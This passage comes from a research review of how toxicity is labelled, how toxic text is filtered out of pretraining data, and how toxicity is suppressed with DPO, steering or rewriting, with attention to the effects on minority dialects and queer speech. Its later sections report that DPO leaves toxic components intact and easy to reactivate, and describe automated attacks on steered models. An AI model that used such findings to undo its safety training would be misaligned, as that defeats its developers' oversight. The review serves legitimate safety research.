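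| 2 | Both say harmful | One says harmful | Harmful | 0.6 |
| 3 | Both say harmful | None says harmful | Harmless | 0.4 |
| 4 | Neither says harmful | None says harmful | Harmless | 0.0 |
| 5 | Neither says harmful | All say harmful | Harmful | 0.6 |

Joke 3 gets the same majority label as joke 4, although both minority raters, Ana and Ben, objected to joke 3. Joke 5 gets the same label as joke 1, although neither of them minded joke 5. Ana and Ben can't win a vote unless at least one other rater agrees with them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that two sentences with similar content can also end up with opposite labels, even when each rater is consistent, which makes the labels harder for a model to learn.

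The alternative is to train on the spread of judgments. Like the labels behind Perspective, a "soft label" records the share of raters who gave each answer, so joke 3 becomes 0.4 harmful and 0.6 harmless. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored some systems by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 0.3 harmful and 0.7 harmless for joke 3 would be off by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A system that gave "harmless" a probability of 1 would be off by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

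Soft labels don't record who gave each answer. Jokes 2 and 5 both score 0.6, but Ana and Ben objected only to joke 2. The competition therefore had a second task, perspectivist prediction, in which systems predicted each rater's answer. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* by showing a language model examples of a person's earlier ratings. Combining these individual predictions also produced competitive soft labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree with one another.

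All of these methods need more data than a majority label does. One of the competition's datasets has 94,342 ratings of 18,778 online exchanges, or about five per exchange, along with details such as the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Even five ratings give only a rough idea of how much people disagree. For example, if a population is evenly divided over a joke, at least four of five randomly chosen raters will agree 37.5% of the time. Collecting raters' beliefs as well, as Sap and colleagues recommend, would mean storing sensitive information about them.

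A cheaper option is to have a model play different raters, but it may exaggerate their differences. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, gave four small open models personalities from the Myers-Briggs test. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled 63% of posts differently when assigned two extraverted types that differ in only one of four traits. In a survey of 293 people, the personality type most likely to label posts as hate speech did so 67.5% of the time, and the rates for most other types were only slightly lower.

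Alternatives to majority voting don't always improve the results. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset whose raters sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. About 43% of their disagreements were over whether a post was hateful or offensive. Classifiers were inaccurate on these posts whether they used majority labels, soft labels or a separate prediction for each rater, although separate predictions made them less overconfident when they were wrong. Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it requires a single correct answer, and the raters didn't agree on one.

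A moderator who knows the full spread of opinions must still decide whether to remove joke 3. One rule would be to remove any joke that most members of the mocked group consider harmful. This rule gives a clear answer when Ana and Ben are the only people to ask, but the annotators in *IYKYK* often split, and the rule would then disregard the group members who were outvoted.

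## Whose writing is lost when training data is filtered for toxicity?

Developers who filter a training corpus use a program to decide which of hundreds of millions of documents to remove, and hardly anyone reads what it removes, whereas a moderator can read a joke before removing it. Critics of filtering often claim together that filters remove text by and about minorities, that models trained on the remaining text handle such text worse, and that minority viewpoints then disappear from what the models write. There is good evidence for the first claim, some for the second, and almost none on the third.

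### Addresses, word lists and classifiers

The crudest filter drops every page from the sites on a blocklist. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used one for its Llama 3 models, as did the developers of FineWeb, a large public web corpus. Such lists mainly catch pornography. They miss a racist comment on a news site because the site isn't on the list.

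Google filtered its C4 corpus with a word list, leaving out any page that contained even one listed word. This filter removes essays about a slur along with abuse that uses it, but keeps demeaning jokes that contain no listed words. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of a listed word that is now a common insult to women, but they all referred to female dogs or other animals.

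Some toxicity filters use a classifier to score text. The Allen Institute for AI filtered Dolma, the open corpus behind its OLMo models, with small classifiers for hate speech and sexual content. A classifier can weigh several words together, but it learns the mistakes of the people who labelled its examples, and different classifiers flag different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024. Of the sentences that Dolma's hate speech classifier flagged, profanity-check, the program used on another corpus, the Pile, flagged only 36%.

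### How a filter can remove more harmless text than toxic text

Imagine a corpus of a million documents, 4% of them toxic, and a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

- The filter removes 80% of the 40,000 toxic documents, which is 32,000.
- It also removes 5% of the 960,000 harmless documents, which is 48,000.

Three in five removed documents are harmless. A developer might accept this, since filtering cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 4% to 0.9% and keeps 95% of the harmless text, but the losses may not be spread evenly.

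Now suppose that 10,000 of the documents are in a minority dialect. They are toxic as often as the others, but the filter's false positive rate on them is 20%.

| | Documents | Toxic ones removed | Harmless ones removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 10,000 | 320 | 1,920 | 22.4% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 31,680 | 47,520 | 8.0% |

The filter removes documents in the dialect at almost three times the rate of other documents. But this raises the false positive rate for the whole corpus only from 5% to 5.15%, so a developer who checks only the average will probably not notice the disparity.

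Toxicity classifiers score dialects differently. When Welbl and colleagues ran Perspective on tweets, 27.9% of those in African American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in the English associated with white Americans. Some of the high-scoring tweets may have been toxic, so these percentages aren't false positive rates.

### What the C4 word list removed

The list of words that Google used to filter C4 was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). A mistake in autocomplete does little harm because the user can finish typing, but C4 leaves out a whole page if it contains a single listed word.

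Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the list and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but held 21% of the text. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to find out what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care, and some consisted of hate speech.

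They also measured how strongly removal was associated with 22 kinds of identity term, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(removed | page mentions the term) / P(removed)].

If the list removed 8% of all pages but 16% of those with a certain term, the PMI would be log 2. A PMI of zero means the list removed pages with the term at the same rate as pages overall.

Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual" as well as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", so the list seems to have removed pages partly because they discussed sexuality. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people. Of the pages with the word "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% of those with the word "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, the list mostly removed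 what it was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay life.

To identify dialect, the researchers used a program that had learned from 60 million tweets and census data which wording is typical of areas with different populations.

| Variety of English the page most resembles | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
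| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The removal rate for genuine African American English could be higher or lower than 42%, because the program used to identify the dialect often mislabels pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked C4 pages that the same program had assigned to the dialect. They found features of it in 45% of the pages to which the program gave a probability of 50% to 60%, and in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the remaining pages were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

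The direction is probably right, though. Deas and colleagues also used a program that detects grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All of these features became rarer after filtering with the word list.

Even so, the dialect is scarce mostly because of what the web crawl collected and C4's other filters, rather than the list. Pages assigned to the dialect make up 0.07% of C4 and would make up only 0.11% without the list.

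### Losses from other filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many each filter would remove. They grouped people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows four of the seven filters.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
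|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list, applied to sentences | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, threshold of 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word list and Dolma's classifier removed mentions of women about two or three times as often as mentions of men. Part of this gap was intended, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor. At a high threshold, Perspective removed very little, and at almost the same rate for each group. The method covers only people notable enough for a database entry, so it doesn't measure the effect on writing by or about anyone else.

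The quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a trusted source, removed far more text than any toxicity filter. But it kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, although developers sometimes expect quality filters to reduce toxicity too.

Quality filters also have social effects. For *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), researchers took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted their owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters for quality or for English on a page from each site. None of the filters was for toxicity, and the study didn't examine race or gender.

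Filters trained to treat pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia as high quality favoured news sites and ranked pages about home improvement and property low. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly worse. One program for identifying English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages were partly in another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. The filters did not always favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' polished pages to do better than individuals' pages, but they did worse, and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

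*Data Caricatures* compared 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that its dialect program had labelled with high confidence. Thirteen were more likely to keep pages in white mainstream English than pages in African American English. These thirteen included the toxicity filters and most of the others. Dropping only the toxicity filter would therefore leave much of the imbalance in place.

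### Queer slang and the Dolma classifier

In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity classifiers on queer slang, which includes many reclaimed slurs. They collected 3,405 harmless uses of more than 500 terms, mostly from Reddit, with some from podcasts and subtitles. The researchers labelled these uses, and 33 volunteers checked a sample.

At a threshold of 0.5, Dolma's classifier flagged 7.8% of these harmless examples. A classifier trained on *ToxiGen* flagged 31%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but both classifiers also gave high scores to some ordinary expressions from drag culture, such as "throw shade". Judging whether 7.8% is unusually high would require running the same classifiers on other informal writing.

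In a separate test with 395 harmful and 395 harmless examples, Dolma's classifier caught 29% of the harmful ones, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 6% of the harmless ones. The *ToxiGen* classifier caught 80% of the harmful examples but flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. A developer who switched from Dolma's classifier to *ToxiGen*'s to catch more abuse could therefore remove about five times as much harmless queer slang.

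### Do models then handle minority text worse?

Dodge and colleagues say worse performance is a direct consequence of removing minority text, but they didn't train models to test this. Welbl and colleagues trained models on the filtered versions of C4 described earlier. They removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, far stricter limits than the 0.7 to 0.9 they consider advisable for moderation. They then measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

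Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text they compared, but not equally:

- **Gender.** The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss rose more for the women.
- **Ethnicity.** Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase after it.
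- **Dialect.** Tweets in African American English already had a loss of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for the white-aligned tweets. This means the model gave each token less than half the probability, on average. Filtering widened the gap.

This is the most direct evidence that filtering makes models worse at minority text. However, it comes from small 2021 models and unusually strict filters. The study also had no comparison model trained on data with as many documents removed at random, and any very large cut might reduce performance most on rare kinds of text.

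*SLAyiNG* made a similar measurement on newer models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. It used bits per byte, a text's total surprisal divided by its length in bytes. All the models predicted slang from African American and Latino queer communities less well than slang not tied to an ethnic group.

Toxicity filtering may not be why a model predicts some slang poorly. Veloso and colleagues took a model trained on Dolma and compared how well it predicted each slang term with the scores that Dolma's filters gave to examples of the term. The model tended to do worse on terms with low quality scores, but its performance had no significant link with toxicity scores, so they suspect the quality filter. Another possibility is that unusual wording is both harder to predict and more likely to be scored as low quality, whatever the filter removed.

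There is better evidence that training on slang helps. Further training on most of the slang examples cut a small OLMo model's bits per byte from 1.61 to 1.34. The model also became less likely to prefer statements hostile to LGBTQ+ people on WinoQueer, a bias test designed with members of that community.

### Human judgment of the filtered models

Welbl and colleagues also checked whether falling toxicity scores meant less toxic text. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model or method, with extra examples chosen from those that Perspective had scored highly. The raters agreed that filtering and other detoxification methods made the models less toxic.

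Some outputs still scored above 0.75 on Perspective after detoxification. The stronger the detoxification, the smaller the share of these outputs that people considered toxic, and after the strongest methods most were false alarms. This is expected because, as toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags.

Many of the outputs still flagged as toxic after filtering mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score would increasingly train the model not to mention gay people.

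The scores were also misleading about dialect. When prompted with tweets in African American English, the filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one continuation that Perspective rated toxic, compared with 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Do minority viewpoints disappear from outputs?

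None of these studies tested whether filtering changes the opinions a model expresses. Removal rates are poor evidence of such a change, because neither dialect nor topic reliably indicates a writer's opinions. Speakers of African American English disagree with one another, many members of minorities write in standard English, and a page that mentions gay people may be by somebody who dislikes them.

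A model's ability to predict a community's language is also a poor guide to how it portrays that community. Across the 25 data mixtures in *SLAyiNG*, models that predicted queer slang better tended to be more biased on WinoQueer, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. Veloso and colleagues suggest that much of the text about queer people in those corpora was hostile or written by outsiders.

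Nor would the loss necessarily reveal a disappearance. Suppose a model became 100 times less likely to produce each 100-token passage about women actors. Its loss on those passages would rise by only

ln(100) / 100 ≈ 0.046 per token.

Welbl and colleagues make this point about filters that block a model's outputs, and warn that a small difference in loss doesn't rule out a large bias.

Researchers could directly test whether filtering silences minority viewpoints by training two models that differ only in the toxicity filter and giving both the same post-training. They could then ask both models about matters on which a minority's views differ from the majority's, and compare the answers with surveys of that minority. Until someone does this, the concern is reasonable but unconfirmed.

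### What open corpora do

Recent open corpora vary widely in how they are filtered. The table shows each corpus's filtering approach and the share of its documents that *Data Caricatures* classified as African American English.

| Corpus | Relevant filtering | Share assigned to African American English |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little; users apply their own filters | 0.18% |
| Dolma | Classifiers for hate speech and sexual content | 0.12% |
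| RefinedWeb | Blocklist of web addresses | 0.12% |
| C4 | Word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Blocklist of web addresses | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Keeps only highly educational pages | 0.0009% |

The shares depend on the unreliable dialect program, and the corpora differ in many other ways. Still, FineWeb has a smaller share than C4 despite having no C4-style word list, so dropping the list doesn't by itself restore the dialect's share. More text with features of the dialect wouldn't always mean better representation either. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 pages with such features were probably not written by a speaker of the dialect, and some were posts by companies imitating it to sell things.

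Developers of leading commercial models disclose much less about filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about it. They found no mention of filtering pretraining data for harm in the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

Arnett and colleagues tried to avoid deleting any text from Common Corpus, a public-domain collection drawn largely from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. An existing toxicity classifier did badly on this collection, reacting to capital letters and to words such as "army". The researchers therefore had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm: racial, sexual, religious and disability-related prejudice, and violence. They then used these ratings to train Celadon, a much faster classifier.

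Most passages with a total score of 3 or less stay as they are. Those with a total of 4 to 6, or with a single score of 3 and nothing else, get a machine-written content warning. If the total is 7 or more, a language model checks the passage and rewrites it without the toxicity, keeping as much of the style and wording as it can.

This keeps far more of the historical record than deletion would, and the warnings might teach a model to recognise prejudice. But a rewritten passage is no longer what its author wrote, which matters if the classifier has mistaken a dialect or a reclaimed slur for abuse. The researchers reduced this risk by telling annotators to ignore slurs and judge the passage's attitude. They had only 15 human-labelled passages to check the machine's ratings against, and they didn't report training a language model on the treated corpus.

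## Is it better to remove toxic text or to train on it and suppress it later?

A developer can remove toxic text before pretraining, or keep it and later train the model not to reproduce it. A model trained on less abuse generates less of it, which favours removal. But training on abuse also helps a model recognise it, and developers increasingly want models that can do this.

### What filtering gains and loses

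Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model from scratch on a different version of C4 or the Pile, another corpus. To make most of the toxicity-filtered versions, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. They measured how much toxic text each model wrote, and how well it recognised toxic text after further training on labelled examples.

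| Documents removed from C4 | Share of data kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on Google's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

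The changes are averages over several tests, relative to a model trained on the whole corpus. The strictest filter halved toxic output and cut recognition by only about 5% on average, but the loss was uneven. The recognition score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on *ToxiGen*, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. If these scores are accuracies, the model made about 50% more errors on the DynaHate examples. Demeaning jokes in clean language are probably more like those examples than like plain insults.

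Removing the least toxic documents produced the best toxicity recognition on every dataset. Longpre and colleagues recommend this filtering for developers building models to detect abuse. A company could therefore train its detector on more toxic text than it uses for its chatbot, although training two models costs more than training one.

The strictest filter also lowered question answering scores by an average of 2.7%. It removed 39% of the training text, and the study had no comparison model with the same amount removed at random, so the drop may have come from having less text to learn from. But less text doesn't always lower scores, since a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved them. Quality filters also increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, perhaps because toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than other documents.

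### Three ways to suppress toxicity

The simplest way to suppress toxicity after pretraining is to train the model further on good examples, as Gehman and colleagues did and as supervised fine-tuning does. This makes the model more likely to produce similar text but doesn't show it what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For detoxification, the preferred continuation is harmless and the rejected one is toxic. Let P be the preferred continuation's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Let N be the same ratio for the rejected continuation. The loss for one pair is

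−ln σ(β ln P − β ln N),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the two ratios. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to −ln [P / (P + N)]. Before training, P and N are both 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the harmless continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to −ln (2 / 2.5), or 0.22.

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, describe a common version:

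1. Run pairs of toxic and harmless texts through the model and record the activations.
2. Subtract the average activation for the toxic texts from the average for the harmless ones. The result is a direction, v, that leads away from toxicity.
3. While the model writes, replace each activation z at the chosen points with z + αsv. Here s is how much activations normally vary along the direction, and α sets the strength.

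Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction v is then (−3, 0). If αs is 0.5, steering changes an activation of (3, 2) to (1.5, 2).

Steering a model too strongly makes its text much less fluent. Wang and colleagues steered 72 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in Meta's Llama 3 8B. At a strength of 5, the average toxicity score fell from 0.48 to 0.32, and fluency, as rated by another model, fell from 1.47 to 1.28. At a strength of 10, toxicity fell to 0.01, but fluency fell to 0.45. Gibberish is rarely toxic, so toxicity scores are of little use without a measure of text quality.

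### What DPO leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a comment was toxic, then used it to find components of the network that make toxic words more likely. One component, for example, raised the likelihood of swearing, and another that of words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

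These components affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic direction from the last layer's activations reduced it to between 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the direction. DPO, which needed only about 6,000 pairs, reduced it to 0.208.

Yet DPO had barely changed the model's parameters, and the toxic components were practically the same as before. Many tiny changes across the network had shifted the activations so that the toxic components switched on less. Lee and colleagues showed that they could easily reactivate these components and make the model toxic again.

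This is less of a concern for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because customers can't edit the activations as they could if they downloaded the model. Filtering the training data doesn't permanently protect a downloadable model either, since people can train it on abuse themselves, as Kilcher did with GPT-J. But they need a collection of abuse and the computing power to train on it, whereas a suppressed model already contains what they want. GPT-2 Medium is also tiny by current standards, and DPO may work differently in a large chatbot.

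### The cost to minority speech

Suppression can also damage harmless text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, an early form of steering that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the activations
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model
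- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The model therefore gave each token in the tweets that mentioned minorities, on average, less than a quarter of its former probability.

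To measure the effect on dialect, Xu and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with equivalents in white-aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the results. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Nobody would use a model at such an extreme setting, but the gap also widened as they strengthened the other methods they measured this way.

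Crowd workers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original. Detoxification reduced quality more when the prompt was in African American English, and continuations from every method tended to go off topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than the original model's only half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones.

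Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labelled comments from which all four methods learn. Raters often mistake African American English for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities. A method that steers a model away from text that resembles the toxic examples will therefore also steer it away from the dialect and the names of minority groups. Some of the damage may also arise because the methods learned from comments on news sites but were tested on tweets.

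Newer methods could easily have the same problem. For instance, the classifier that helped Lee and colleagues generate toxic examples for DPO was also trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

### Do the methods of 2026 test for this cost?

The main experiments in *CausalDetox* do not. The method tries to steer only the attention heads that cause toxic output, rather than all heads whose activations are associated with it. On prompts based on *ToxiGen*, it reduced Llama 3 8B's toxicity score from 0.25 to 0.18, compared with 0.21 for ordinary steering. Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 findings and warn that detoxification could censor marginalised voices, but they measured only toxicity, perplexity and fluency. Two people also rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method produced each one. The toxic share fell from 24% to 18%, a difference of about three outputs.

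Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead. Their program makes small random changes to the representation, scores the resulting continuations with Perspective, and moves the representation in the direction that lowers the score, repeating this until the score is below 0.5. With GPT-2 Large, the share of difficult prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in three attempts fell from 64% to 0.3%.

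Such a low figure is unsurprising when the method is both optimised and evaluated with Perspective. More convincingly, the method still did better than its rivals when Saglam and Kalogerias evaluated the results with a different classifier. But they too measured toxicity and perplexity without comparing dialects. If Perspective scores a harmless continuation in African American English above 0.5, the program will keep changing the prompt's representation until the model writes something else.

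### Training on 4chan to make a model less toxic

If suppression leaves the mechanisms that produce toxic text in place, it might work better on a model that has learned clearly what toxicity is. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by adding posts from 4chan's /pol/ board to the training data.

Their reasoning starts from how a model represents features, such as whether a text is rude or is in French. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction among the activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

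Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Entanglement matters because moving an activation a distance d along one direction also moves it d(vᵢ · vⱼ) along another. If the directions for toxicity and informal writing overlapped by 0.8, steering 5 units away from toxicity would also move the activation 4 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 1 unit, and the developer could steer harder without spoiling the text.

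Li and colleagues first trained a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. With so little room, at least two features must overlap by

√[(12 − 4) / (11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43.

Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, toxicity may become entangled with unrelated features in a model trained on filtered text, because that text contains so little abuse.

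For the main experiment, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of C4 plus a varying amount of 4chan text, which made up 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture. For steering, they shifted the activations of 30 attention heads. They also tried DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Perspective scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

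| Training data | Treatment | Toxicity on *ToxiGen* | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
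| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering reversed this, reducing its toxicity on *ToxiGen* from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only from 41.4 to 36.3. After steering, toxicity was lowest when 10% of the training data was toxic. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

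Weak steering also did little harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text. The loss of 2.65 means that the model gave each token about 5% less probability, on average, than the untreated clean model did. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23, which means that each token got, on average, little more than half the probability the untreated clean model gave it. The very low toxicity score of 2.6 therefore comes from a badly damaged model.

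The fairest comparison is between models with similar losses. On *ToxiGen*, the 4chan model with medium steering scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, far better than the clean model's 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the steered model had no advantage, scoring 14.3 to the clean model's 13.3. The researchers had also used *ToxiGen* to measure how well each attention head distinguished toxic text. If they used those measurements to choose which heads to steer, the *ToxiGen* results may overstate how well the method works.

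The DPO results are better evidence, because developers widely use preference training and the advantage appears on both tests. After DPO, the 4chan model had toxicity scores of 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model, at almost the same loss. Toxic data helped little with supervised fine-tuning, after which the clean model scored 39.3 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 37.6. With only two models per mixture, that gap could be chance.

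Even a plain instruction to be respectful worked better on the 4chan model than on the clean one. It reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8, but left the clean model's score almost unchanged at 31.0.

Li and colleagues also tested the models against automatically generated attacks. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. If the attacks are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

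The proposed explanation is less well supported than the results. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head. Classifiers for the model trained with 25% 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxicity on average. More of that model's heads also yielded especially accurate classifiers, which matters when steering uses only the best heads. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove that toxicity had become less entangled with other features.

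### Evidence for removing or rewriting toxic text

The BabyLM experiment described earlier supports removal, because a small model trained without the toxic sentences was less likely to prefer stereotypes. The model did slightly worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge, but Trhlik and colleagues found that removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much.

Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences without the toxicity, instead of removing them. This kept nearly all the text and slightly improved performance, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own biases. Models may also still learn a prejudice from a polite version of a prejudiced sentence.

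Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had more success with rewriting, though they measured toxic output rather than stereotypes. Their system has three steps:

1. A language model receives a hateful text and an instruction to rewrite it harmlessly.
2. A smaller model that has learned from hate speech runs alongside. Where it finds a word much likelier than the main model does, the system makes that word less likely.
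3. The system generates several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

They then trained existing models further on the rewritten texts. The chance that GPT-2 XL would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 59% to 16%. The paper's abstract gives GPT-2 XL's starting point as 42%, but that figure is the result of the best rival methods.

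Some of this improvement may come from repetition. For GPT-2 XL, the variety of word pairs across the 25 continuations fell by about half. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is 72% when they are independent, but only 5% when they are all the same. A model can therefore improve on this measure by repeating itself. Shao and colleagues also report the average of the highest scores, which has the same weakness. The average toxicity of all the continuations would be a better check.

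They describe their method as a way to clean data before pretraining, but tested it only on models already pretrained on unfiltered text. They also acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone. Jokes are especially awkward to rewrite because the insult can be part of the meaning. The Superman joke, for example, can't keep its meaning without saying that Upper Egyptians are stupid.

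### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Before any suppression, models trained on toxic data were more toxic or more biased in every experiment. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models wrote less toxic text, BabyLM was less biased without its toxic sentences, and Olmo-1B was more toxic with 4chan data than without it. Toxic data helped only after DPO, steering or an instruction. This benefit fits the 2023 finding that models trained on more toxic text are better at recognising it.

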